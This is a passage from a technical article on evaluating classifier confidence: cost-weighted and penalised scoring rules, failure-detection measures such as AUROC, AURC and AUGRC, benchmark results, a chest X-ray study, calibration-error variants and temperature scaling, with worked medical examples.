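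| Blurred ship, wrong at 0.45 | 0.101 | 0 |
| Horse on a highway, wrong at 0.97 | 0.470 | 0.875 |

The penalty for the horse is now seven times the penalty for the desk, up from just under four times under the plain Brier score. The ship has no penalty because every clinic would refer it. Its review still has a cost, but the classifier could not have avoided that by stating a different confidence. Because thresholds outside the range have no weight, the score also does not distinguish between 0.45 and 0.75, so a developer who wants strict propriety should give the other thresholds a little weight.

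It may seem simpler to multiply the loss on wrong answers by a constant. Gerds and colleagues proposed something similar in 2008, with one multiplier for the squared errors on ill patients and another for those on healthy ones. Zhu and colleagues object that such multipliers don't follow from the costs of decisions and are hard to interpret. They also destroy propriety. If wrong answers count $k$ times, the confidence with the lowest expected Brier loss is

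$$c^{*} = \frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}$$

For a label with a 90% chance of being right and $k = 10$, the best confidence to state under this score is 0.47. A developer who tuned a classifier with it would make the classifier hesitant about good answers and fill the reviewers' queue with them.

### Deciding who needs a biopsy

Zhu and colleagues tested their score on men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer instead of treating it. These patients have regular biopsies to check whether the cancer has become more dangerous. A low-risk patient who skips the next biopsy avoids the chance of infection, but might delay treatment he needs.

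The biopsy plays the same role here as the review. In the example, missing a progressive cancer costs about seven times as much as an unnecessary biopsy, so patients should have the biopsy if their risk is above

$$t = \frac{1}{1 + 7} = \frac{1}{8}$$

A patient should skip the biopsy only if the model's confidence that he doesn't have a high-grade cancer is above 87.5%.

The threshold varies between patients, since some are more prone to infection than others. The researchers therefore used two smooth weight curves that both peak at 1/8. The wider one, Beta(2, 8), puts 95% of its weight below 0.43, and the narrower one, Beta(3, 15), puts 95% below 0.33.

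The data covered 3,384 biopsies from 1,612 patients. The researchers fitted four versions of a standard statistical model on half the patients and tested them on the other half. The first version learned from the actual biopsy results. For the others, they added simulated errors to the results, as if less accurate clinics had supplied them. The last version also received a simulated extra measurement that helped predict cancer.

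| Results used to fit the model | Plain Brier (halved) | Beta(2, 8) | Beta(3, 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual results | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 25% of cancers missed, 5% false alarms | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.087 |
| 15% errors in both directions | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| 15% errors in both directions, extra measurement | 0.078 | 0.096 | 0.095 |

The last model was slightly better than the others at ranking patients by risk, but it overestimated the risk of low-risk patients, the range that matters for biopsy decisions. It did worse than the first model on the plain Brier score, though the difference was small and could have been due to chance. The first model did clearly better on both weighted scores. All four models also ranked in the same order on both, which suggests that the exact shape of the weights matters little as long as they are in roughly the right place.

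A simulation with a million patients shows the effect without the noise. Zhu and colleagues distorted a perfectly calibrated model in two ways. One version exaggerated the high risks, while the other understated the low ones, making its predictions overconfident that healthy-looking patients were healthy. Both versions had a plain Brier score of 0.107. With most of the weight on low thresholds, the second version scored worse, at 0.123 compared with 0.108 for the first. This weighting therefore identifies the version whose false reassurance would lead patients to go without treatment.

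Someone still has to choose the weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest showing physicians a set of patients with their estimated risks, asking which ones they would treat, and deriving the distribution of thresholds from their answers. This takes more work than computing a Brier score, and a developer whose classifier will serve many unknown users may have no physicians to ask. Equal weights are a reasonable default in that case, but like any other weights, they are a guess about how serious each kind of mistake is.

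### Scoring every right answer above every wrong one

Another group of researchers has a different objection to the Brier and log scores. Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, compare two forecasts for a picture whose true class is the second of three. The first gives the classes probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, and is barely right. The second gives 0.51, 0.49 and 0, and is wrong. Their Brier losses are

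$$0.33^2 + 0.66^2 + 0.33^2 = 0.653 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.51^2 + 0.51^2 + 0^2 = 0.520$$

The wrong forecast gets the better score. The log score also ranks it higher, with a loss of 0.71 against 1.08 for the correct forecast. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a score should never rank a wrong forecast above a correct one, because the purpose of a classifier is to find the right class. They call a scoring rule superior if every right answer scores better than every wrong one, and show that neither score has this property when there are more than two classes.

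To fix this, they add a fixed penalty to the loss of every wrong answer. The penalty equals the largest loss a right answer can have, which occurs when the probabilities are almost equal. With $K$ classes, this is $(K-1)/K$ for the Brier score and $\ln K$ for the log score. In the example, the penalised Brier loss of the wrong forecast is $0.520 + 0.667 = 1.187$, well above the right forecast's 0.653.

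Unlike the multiplier, the penalty preserves strict propriety. A classifier incurs the fewest penalties on average by naming the most likely class, which an honest forecast already does. The one exception arises if the scorer counts every tied class as a right answer, because a classifier that gives all classes the same probability then never incurs the penalty. A fixed rule for breaking ties prevents this.

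Ahmadian and colleagues tested the penalised scores on nine sets of sensor data, such as movement recordings and air-quality measurements. During training, they used each score to decide which version of a network to keep. They then measured the chosen version's F1 score, which combines how many members of a class the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class. Selecting with the penalised scores gave a higher average F1 in every comparison, by 0.03 to 7.1 points for the Brier score and 0.15 to 8.6 for the log score. These gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because F1 depends only on the labels and so favours a selection score that includes a count of wrong labels.

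### The smallest penalty that works

Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, calculates that the penalty was larger than it had to be. The original paper considered only the worst score that a right answer can get. But a wrong answer never has a Brier loss below 0.5, a value it reaches when the true class and one other class each get a probability of one half. The penalty only has to close the gap between the two:

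$$\frac{K-1}{K} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{K-2}{2K}$$

With 13 classes, the worst right answer has a loss of 0.923, so the gap is 0.423 and any penalty above that is enough. The published penalty is 4.00 times the gap with three classes and 2.11 times the gap with twenty. For the log score, the gap is $\ln(K/2)$. Both gaps are zero with two classes, because a right answer then always gives the true class at least half the probability.

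An unnecessarily large penalty makes the score more like a simple count of errors and less sensitive to the quality of the probabilities. According to Ahmadian, the experiments in the original paper used an even larger penalty than the published one, equivalent to 12 with 13 classes. The code averaged the Brier loss over the classes but did not reduce the penalty to match. But the pseudocode in the 2024 version does reduce it, so it is unclear which penalty produced the reported results.

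Ahmadian also tested whether the size of the penalty affects which network a developer would keep. The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each under four conditions: normal training, less training data, deliberately wrong labels, and both less data and wrong labels. For each of the eight combinations of dataset and condition, Ahmadian trained five networks from different random starts and used the penalty only to choose which stage of training to keep.

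Average F1 was 0.36 points higher with the published Brier penalty than with a penalty just above the gap, but the 95% interval ran from 0.20 points lower to 0.92 points higher. The log score gave a similar result. Treating all 90 comparisons as independent, including ten from a dataset added later, would make the difference statistically significant. Ahmadian rejects that analysis because many comparisons share a training run or dataset.

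On the four harder ten-class tests, average F1 rose from 0.633 with no penalty to 0.648 with the published penalty and 0.653 with an extremely large one. Expected calibration error also rose, from 0.194 to 0.225 and 0.248. On the added dataset, which has 47 classes of handwritten characters, a larger penalty did not improve F1.

The experiment can't establish whether superiority itself had any effect. Ahmadian had planned to compare the penalised Brier score with a mixture of Brier score and error rate that was supposed to lack superiority. But the mixture was the penalised score multiplied by a constant, so nearly all the tested versions had superiority too. Choosing networks directly by their error rate gave practically the same F1 as the largest penalties. Ahmadian was also lead author on the original proposal, so there is still no independent test.

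### Whether the wrong forecast deserved its better score

One objection to the example that motivates superiority is that the wrong forecast may have deserved the better score. It gave the true class a probability of 0.49 and correctly ruled out the third class, while the right forecast gave the true class only 0.34. A physician who received both forecasts would learn more from the wrong one.

Even when a system acts on the label immediately, its owner should prefer the second kind of forecast. Consider a machine that sorts each item into one of three bins. It has no use for the 0.49, and on this item the first forecast leads to the right bin and the second to the wrong one. But the first forecast was right largely by luck. A calibrated classifier that always gives forecasts like the first will be right 34% of the time, while one that always gives forecasts like the second will be right 51%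 of the time.

The penalised Brier score gives the same ranking, with average losses of 1.11 for the first classifier and 0.83 for the second. Superiority applies to single answers, not to averages. A classifier with slightly more errors can have a better average penalised score if its probabilities are good enough. Developers compare classifiers by averages, so the guarantee has little bearing on their choice. If they care about the number of errors, they can report the error rate alongside a proper score, which keeps the two kinds of information separate.

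The fixed penalty also does little to target confident errors, because it adds the same amount to every wrong answer. The table below assumes three classes, with all the remaining probability on one other class, which is the true class when the answer is wrong. The last column gives the costs for the clinic with perfect reviewers at 0.1 each.

| Answer | Brier | Penalised Brier | Cost to the clinic |
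|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right (0.95) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Hesitant and right (0.55) | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.1 |
| Hesitant and wrong (0.55) | 0.605 | 1.272 | 0.1 |
| Confident and wrong (0.95) | 1.805 | 2.472 | 1 |

The confident error costs the clinic 10 times as much as the hesitant error, but the penalty reduces the ratio of their losses from 3 to 1.9. The penalty also raises the loss of the hesitant error from 1.5 to 3.1 times that of the hesitant correct answer, although both cost the clinic the same.

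With two classes, adding a fixed penalty is equivalent to putting extra weight on the threshold of 0.5. This suits users who always act on the more likely label. A clinic that refers every case with confidence below 0.9 needs the extra weight at 0.9, where it raises the penalty for a confident error nine times as much as it raises the penalty for a hesitant correct answer.

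## Whether confidence separates wrong answers from right ones

A clinic that refers every answer with confidence below 0.9 relies on its classifier being less confident when it is wrong. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. As the first section noted, a classifier that is right on 76% of its pictures and gives every answer a confidence of 0.76 is perfectly calibrated. But with any threshold, the clinic would have to either accept all of its answers or refer all of them.

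Failure detection is the task of using confidence to pick out likely errors. How well it works depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. Halving every confidence would ruin a classifier's calibration, but a clinic that refers pictures below a confidence threshold would still refer the same ones if it halved the threshold too.

### Comparing right and wrong answers in pairs

The AUROC for failures is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a plot whose area equals this chance. With $n_R$ right answers and $n_W$ wrong ones,

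$$\text{AUROC}_f = \frac{1}{n_R\,n_W}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The constant classifier scores 0.5, the same as random confidences, because every pair is a tie.

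The calibrated classifier from the first section gave 60% of its right answers with confidence 0.9 and 80% of its wrong ones with confidence 0.6. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, the right answer therefore has the higher confidence in $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$ of pairs. Another 44% are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is $0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70$.

The overconfident classifier from the same section has an AUROC of 0.71, which makes it slightly better by this measure, although it makes 300 errors instead of 250 and is worse calibrated. AUROC does not measure how many errors a classifier makes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, warn that this can distort comparisons between methods that alter the classifier itself. A training method that makes a network less accurate may raise the network's AUROC by adding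 errors that are easy to detect.

### Setting aside the least confident answers

Another approach is to count the errors that remain after the clinic refers its least confident answers. Put the $n$ answers in order from most to least confident, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the clinic accepts the first $k$ answers, its coverage is $k/n$. Its selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

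$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and the area under it, AURC, is the average over all coverages:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the accepted errors by the number of all pictures instead. They call the result generalised risk, and its average is the AUGRC:

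$$\tilde{R}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i \qquad\qquad \text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \tilde{R}_k$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a classifier labels ten pictures and gets one wrong, and that the error has the highest confidence. Selective risk is then 1 if the clinic accepts one answer, 1/2 if it accepts two, and so on down to 1/10, which averages 0.293. Generalised risk is 1/10 at every coverage, so the AUGRC is 0.10. The values fall as the error moves down the order:

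| Place of the error, by confidence | AURC | AUGRC | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.293 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2nd | 0.193 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 3rd | 0.143 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 5th | 0.085 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 10th | 0.010 | 0.01 | 1 |

Moving the error from first place to second lowers AURC by 0.10, more than a third of the total drop from first place to last. AUGRC falls by 0.01 each time the error moves down one place.

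In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derive the weight of each error in AURC. In a large test set, an error with higher confidence than a share $u$ of all answers has a weight of $-\ln(1-u)$. Its weight in AUGRC is $u$. These are the log loss and the linear loss for a wrong answer, with its rank in place of its confidence. Like the log loss, the AURC weight has no upper limit, whereas in AUGRC no error can count more than twice the average.

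The linear loss was a poor way to score confidence because it rewarded exaggeration. Rank-based measures avoid this problem because moving one answer up moves another down. On average, both AURC and AUGRC are lowest when confidence ranks the answers by their true chance of being right.

Published AURC values also depend on how researchers calculate the area under the curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and measures the area from a coverage of $1/n$ to 1. By that rule, the first AURC in the table would be 0.264 instead of 0.293. The difference is small in a large test set, but it could still exceed the gap between two similar methods.

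### How much the most confident error should count

Traub and colleagues consider AURC's weight on confident errors excessive. They argue that selective risk is the right measure for a patient whose scan the clinic has already accepted, because it gives the chance that the accepted answer is wrong. A researcher comparing methods hasn't accepted any answers yet, and should measure how often an incoming picture leads to an unnoticed error. In the ten-picture example, accepting only the most confident answer gives a selective risk of 100%, but only one picture in ten leads to an unnoticed error.

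Traub and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from CIFAR-10. They compared DeepGamblers, a method that trains the network to abstain on uncertain pictures, with a score based on how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes. DeepGamblers was more accurate and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, yet its AURC was worse. A handful of very confident errors, out of the network's 446, were enough to cause the reversal. They found that many of those pictures were ambiguous or mislabeled. Like the log score, AURC is therefore sensitive to a few bad labels.

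The choice of measure also affects which confidence score looks best. In a comparison of 13 scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers score rose from eighth place to third. The rankings were fairly stable when the researchers resampled the test images 500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes. Three of the researchers, including Jaeger, had recommended AURC as the primary measure two years earlier.

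The strongest argument for AURC applies to systems that answer only when their confidence is very high. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) prefers excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, because AUGRC gives less weight to low coverage. The two measures ranked the study's methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though the data were computer programs rather than images.

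Suppose a laboratory automates only the 50 most confident of 1,000 answers and staff check the rest. An error ranked first in confidence goes unnoticed, but staff will catch one ranked 500th. AURC weights the error ranked first about eleven times as heavily as the one ranked 500th, while AUGRC weights it only twice as heavily. AURC is closer to the laboratory's needs, but it also weights an error ranked first two and a half times as heavily as one ranked 50th, though both are equally bad for the laboratory. A developer who knows the planned coverage can avoid this problem by reporting the selective risk at that coverage. For general comparisons between methods, AUGRC seems the better default.

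*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that if two classifiers are equally accurate, one has the better risk-coverage curve at every point exactly when it also has the better ROC curve at every point. In that case AUROC, AURC and AUGRC all rank the same classifier higher, so they can conflict only if the curves cross or the accuracies differ.

None of the three distinguishes a serious error from a trivial one if it counts every error as 1. *UtilityBench* (2026), which deals with language models, proves this for AURC by showing that the curve stays the same when two errors of different severity are swapped. In a clinic, those errors could be a missed cancer and a harmless confusion between two benign conditions. Developers can instead replace $e_i$ with a measure of the error's severity, and Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC with such replacements in mind.

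### Trading accuracy against separation

AUGRC has a further advantage, because it splits neatly into accuracy and AUROC. With accuracy $\text{acc}$,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\cdot\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

AUGRC is the chance that, for two pictures drawn at random, the classifier gets the first one wrong and is more confident about it than about the second. The formula's first term covers the cases where the second answer is right, and its second term covers those where both are wrong. The formula treats the curve as continuous, so it gives 0.095 instead of 0.10 for the first row of the ten-picture table. With thousands of pictures, the difference is negligible.

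| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC for failures | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant confidence of 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.120 |
| Same accuracy, perfect separation | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.029 |
| More accurate, random confidences | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| Calibrated, from the first section | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.088 |
| Overconfident, from the first section | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.105 |

By this measure, a classifier that is right 76% of the time and whose confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones is about as good as one that is right 94% of the time but whose confidence doesn't help tell them apart. The calibrated classifier again scores better than the overconfident one, because its higher accuracy outweighs its slightly lower AUROC.

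Differentiating the formula gives the exchange rate between the two. One point of accuracy is worth

$$\frac{1-\text{AUROC}_f}{1-\text{acc}} + \frac{\text{AUROC}_f}{\text{acc}}$$

points of AUROC. If the AUROC is 0.85, that comes to 1.7 points at 76% accuracy, 3.9 at 95% and 16 at 99%. A classifier that seldom errs has few errors left to detect, so better separation gains it little. The rate assumes that every coverage matters equally, which a clinic with a known cost of review would not accept.

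Some researchers use excess AURC to remove accuracy from the comparison altogether, but it still depends on accuracy, as Traub and colleagues and the malware study both caution. If the confidences are pure noise, excess AURC in a large test set is $-\text{acc}\ln(\text{acc})$, which is 0.21 at 76% accuracy but 0.09 at 90%, although confidence is equally useless in both cases.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

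Before 2022, four separate fields were developing confidence scores, each using different measures to test them. Jaeger and colleagues brought this work together in a benchmark called FD-Shifts. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pictures of house numbers, photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam), tissue slides from hospitals (CAMELYON-17) and BREEDS, which sorts ImageNet pictures into 13 broad classes.

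The test pictures included ordinary ones and three kinds of unfamiliar ones. The first kind showed new varieties of a known class, such as an ape of a species absent from the training pictures. The second had one of 15 corruptions, such as blur, at one of five strengths. The third belonged to classes that were not in the training pictures, so any label the network gave was wrong.

Besides softmax confidence, the researchers tested the largest logit and the average softmax output over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off (dropout). They also tested methods designed to detect errors or unfamiliar pictures. One of these, ConfidNet, trains an extra network to predict the probability of the true class. The table shows some of the AURC results for conventional image networks.

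| Confidence score | iWildCam, ordinary | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, new varieties | CIFAR-100, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.230 | 0.321 |
| Softmax averaged with dropout | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.217 | 0.318 |
| Largest logit | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.233 | 0.270 |
| ConfidNet | 0.143 | 0.073 | 0.232 | 0.285 |
| DeepGamblers | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.376 | 0.291 |
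| DeVries and Taylor (2018) | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.338 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures, though the largest logit and some other scores often did better on unseen classes. Averaging softmax outputs also usually did a little better than using a single one, which Traub and colleagues confirmed with AUGRC, but it takes 50 runs per picture.

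The ConfidNet results show why the comparison has to include accuracy. Its developers had reported a better AUROC than the dropout average on both CIFAR collections, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC and AUGRC on both collections. Because the two metrics agree, this finding doesn't depend on how heavily one counts the most confident errors.

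The researchers also found that rounding made softmax confidence look worse at separating wrong answers from right ones than it is. When one logit is much larger than the others, standard 32-bit precision rounds the confidence to exactly 1, so all such answers tie. For a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, this happened to 82% of the answers on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 with no change to the network. Earlier studies that computed softmax at 32 bits may therefore have underrated it.

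### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

FD-Shifts used fairly small networks and acknowledges that the conventional ones were not state of the art, but its main conclusion has held up reasonably well. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) still described softmax confidence as the best score across many datasets and networks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform the simple scores, and cites a medical benchmark in which no single score was best everywhere.

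The strongest challenge comes from Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They compared 20 scores on five ImageNet networks, using corrupted pictures, photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, and drawings and other renditions of familiar objects. They ran 77 tests per network, or 385 in all. The table shows the average AUROC for detecting failures on three of the networks.

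| Confidence score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Largest logit | 0.8016 | 0.8083 | 0.7854 |
| Agreement with similar training pictures | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

The third score, the Mahalanobis distance, is the older comparison with training pictures that Wong and colleagues wanted to replace. It measures how far the model's internal features for a picture lie from the typical features of each class. On ViT-B/16, it did worse than chance.

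Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, takes the features from the network's second-to-last layer and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most, since softmax already captures most of the information there. It then measures how far the remainder lies from training pictures with the same label and combines the result with softmax confidence, which gets between 70% and 95% of the weight. CANARY matched or beat softmax on excess AURC in 382 of the 385 tests and had the best result of all 20 scores in 308.

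At least one method now beats softmax, but the gains are small. Even on EfficientNet-B4, where softmax was weakest, CANARY ordered only about nine more pairs per 1,000 correctly than softmax did. Another method beat CANARY on CIFAR-100 but did much worse than softmax on some ImageNet tests. Shin and Kim point out that CANARY can't catch an error if the picture looks typical of the wrong class. No independent researchers have tested CANARY yet.

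Unseen classes remain a separate problem, because the score that best detects them is often not the one that best detects ordinary errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) therefore uses two scores, each with its own threshold, and extends AURC to test sets that contain both known and unseen classes. At each coverage, its measure uses the pair of thresholds that gives the lowest risk. By this definition, two scores can never do worse than one, which accounts for some of the improvement. A clinic that has to fix its thresholds in advance should expect a smaller improvement.

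### Flagging errors in chest X-rays at new hospitals

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested failure detection under conditions closer to clinical use. They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested them on other patients from the same hospital and on patients from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network classified up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, as present or absent, for a total of 303,768 decisions.

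The researchers focused on flags, decisions that a finding was present. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site. The researchers measured confidence by the margin, the distance between the network's output and the cutoff for that finding. The margin's AUROC for failures was between 0.61 and 0.69, well below the ImageNet figures. One likely reason is that every flag has already passed the cutoff, which removes the most obvious negatives from the comparison.

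At every site, keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, the share fell from 56.6% to 42.1%, a third of the improvement possible with perfect separation, which would have lowered it to about 13%. The network raised 1,160 flags there, of which 504 were correct, and about 168 of the correct ones were in the less confident half. A hospital that discarded that half would lose a third of the true findings, so a physician would still have to review that half.

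Many developers show a heatmap, or saliency map, next to each decision to indicate which parts of the image influenced it, so that a physician can notice if the network relied on the wrong area. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to a failure detector that used the margin and whether the network's output changed when they mirrored the X-ray. The detector's AUROC never improved by more than 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals.

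For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, adding the map measure made the detector worse. At the NIH hospital, flags whose maps concentrated on the chest were wrong slightly more often than other flags with the same confidence, so the detector learned to rate them as less reliable. In Hanoi, such flags were right more often. Much of this reversal is probably due to differences in which findings the network flagged at each hospital. Label quality may also have contributed, because NIH took its labels from written reports, while panels of radiologists labelled the images from the other sites. The study did not test physicians using the maps, so the maps could still help people in ways this measure doesn't capture.

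The cutoffs transferred badly. With the cutoff chosen on NIH data, DenseNet-121 found 42% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but less than 1% at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford patients with edema above those without it quite well, with an ordinary AUROC above 0.82. Chapagai and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to reset the cutoffs using a local sample.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a hospital that tests a single threshold needs a sample of at least 59 accepted answers with no errors. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the best, one of them may pass by luck. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which compares 315 rules for accepting answers, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence for each rule. With the same correction for 315 rules, the hospital would need 171 accepted answers with no errors.

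## What recalibration does to wrong answers and to right ones

Chapagai and colleagues advise resetting a cutoff, which changes which answers a hospital accepts. Recalibration instead changes the classifier's confidences, based on held-out pictures with known labels. Developers mostly use it to reduce overconfidence. But nobody knows yet whether the classifier's answer for a new picture is right, so a method that lowers confidence in wrong answers will usually lower it in some right ones too.

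### Too high or too low

Before adjusting confidences, a developer needs to know whether they are too high or too low, which ECE does not show. Comparing average confidence with accuracy shows the overall direction of the error, but opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a classifier gives 500 answers at 0.6, of which 350 are right, and 500 at 0.9, of which 400 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, but confidence is 0.10 too low in the first group and 0.10 too high in the second.

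*V-ECE* splits the calibration error into two parts that can't cancel. If $a(c)$ is the true share of right answers among those with confidence $c$, the parts are

$$\text{over} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(c - a(c),\,0)\bigr] \qquad\qquad \text{under} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(a(c) - c,\,0)\bigr]$$

The overconfident and underconfident parts add up to the calibration error. The overconfident part minus the underconfident part equals average confidence minus accuracy. In the example, each part is 0.05. The overconfident classifier from the first section has an overconfident part of 0.05 and an underconfident part of zero.

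The hard part is estimating $a(c)$ from a limited test set. Chance alone pushes the share of right answers in each bin above or below the confidence, and ECE counts every such deviation as an error. V-ECE avoids this by using different answers for two steps. It fits a recalibration rule on four fifths of the test answers, then applies the rule to the remaining fifth only to decide whether each confidence is too high or too low. Write $z_i$ for the confidence that the rule suggests, and let $r_i$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The estimates are

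$$\widehat{\text{over}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z_i < c_i}(c_i - r_i) \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{under}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z_i > c_i}(r_i - c_i)$$

The procedure rotates through the five parts, so every answer is a test case once. If the rule gets the direction wrong for some answers, their terms are negative on average, which tends to make the estimate too low.

The researchers tested the split on invented two-class data with a known true $a(c)$. When the data contained only overconfidence, the method found no underconfidence. When the data contained equal amounts of both, it attributed half the error to each. On realistic two-class tasks, V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true calibration error, while ordinary ECE with 15 equal bins typically overstated it by a third. Those tasks used tabular data, not images, so the exact figures may not carry over to image classifiers.

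### Calibration errors that reward misreporting

The trust score improved when a classifier exaggerated its confidence. Calibration errors can also improve when confidences become less useful, though this weakness is milder. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier rarely has a measured ECE of zero. For the calibrated classifier from the first section, with 500 answers at 0.6 and 500 at 0.9, ECE averages about 0.014. If its developers replaced every confidence with 0.75, the average would fall to 0.010, because chance deviations in the two groups would partly cancel. ECE would improve even though users could no longer use the confidences to tell more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

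Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, call a calibration error truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. Squaring the gap in each bin instead of taking its absolute value makes the error truthful when the quantity to be forecast is fixed, such as whether a picture shows a cat, but not when it is confidence, because a classifier can also change the label its confidence refers to.

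Suppose there are ten classes, and every picture has a 50% chance of being a cat, a 40% chance of being a dog and a 10% chance of being a frog. One classifier reports these probabilities and predicts "cat" with confidence 0.5. Another gives every class a probability of 0.1 and breaks the tie by predicting "frog". Both are perfectly calibrated, because the first is right half the time and the second is right 10% of the time. But accuracy measured on $n$ pictures varies less by chance for the second classifier, so the expected squared error between its confidence and its measured accuracy is only $0.09/n$, compared with $0.25/n$ for the first.

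The correction by Lu and colleagues adds the error rate divided by the number of answers:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{m}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in B_m}(c_i - r_i)\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1 - \text{acc}}{n}$$

The honest classifier now has an expected error of $0.75/n$ and the dishonest one $0.99/n$. The added term is at most $1/n$, so it is negligible in a large test set.

They also examined many versions of one small network, MobileNetV3, saved during 40 training runs on CIFAR-100 and recalibrated afterwards. The table gives the rank correlation between each version's error rate and its measured calibration error. A value near 1 means the more accurate versions also looked better calibrated.

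| Measure | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Corrected confidence error | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Truthful error, class by class | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

With ordinary ECE, changing the number of bins reversed the conclusion. With the corrected error, the conclusion kept its direction but weakened a lot, and only the class-by-class version was really stable. A calibration error isn't normally expected to agree with accuracy, but the recalibrated versions were all close to calibrated. For such classifiers, a truthful error behaves almost like a proper score, so it mostly measures how informative their probabilities are.

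### Temperature scaling step by step

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced in their 2017 paper, is the best-known way to recalibrate a network. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer sets aside labelled pictures that the network did not train on, records its logits for them, and searches for the temperature $T$ that gives the best average log score on those pictures. The classifier then divides its logits for every new picture by that $T$. A temperature above 1 lowers all the confidences, and one below 1 raises them. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy do not change.

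With two classes, a confidence of $c$ becomes

$$\frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + (1-c)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A confidence of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, drops to about 0.81, or odds of 4.4 to 1. The formula doesn't use the true label, so right and wrong answers that start with the same confidence change by the same amount.

| Answer | Confidence before | Confidence after | Brier loss before | Brier loss after |
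|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.003 | 0.035 |
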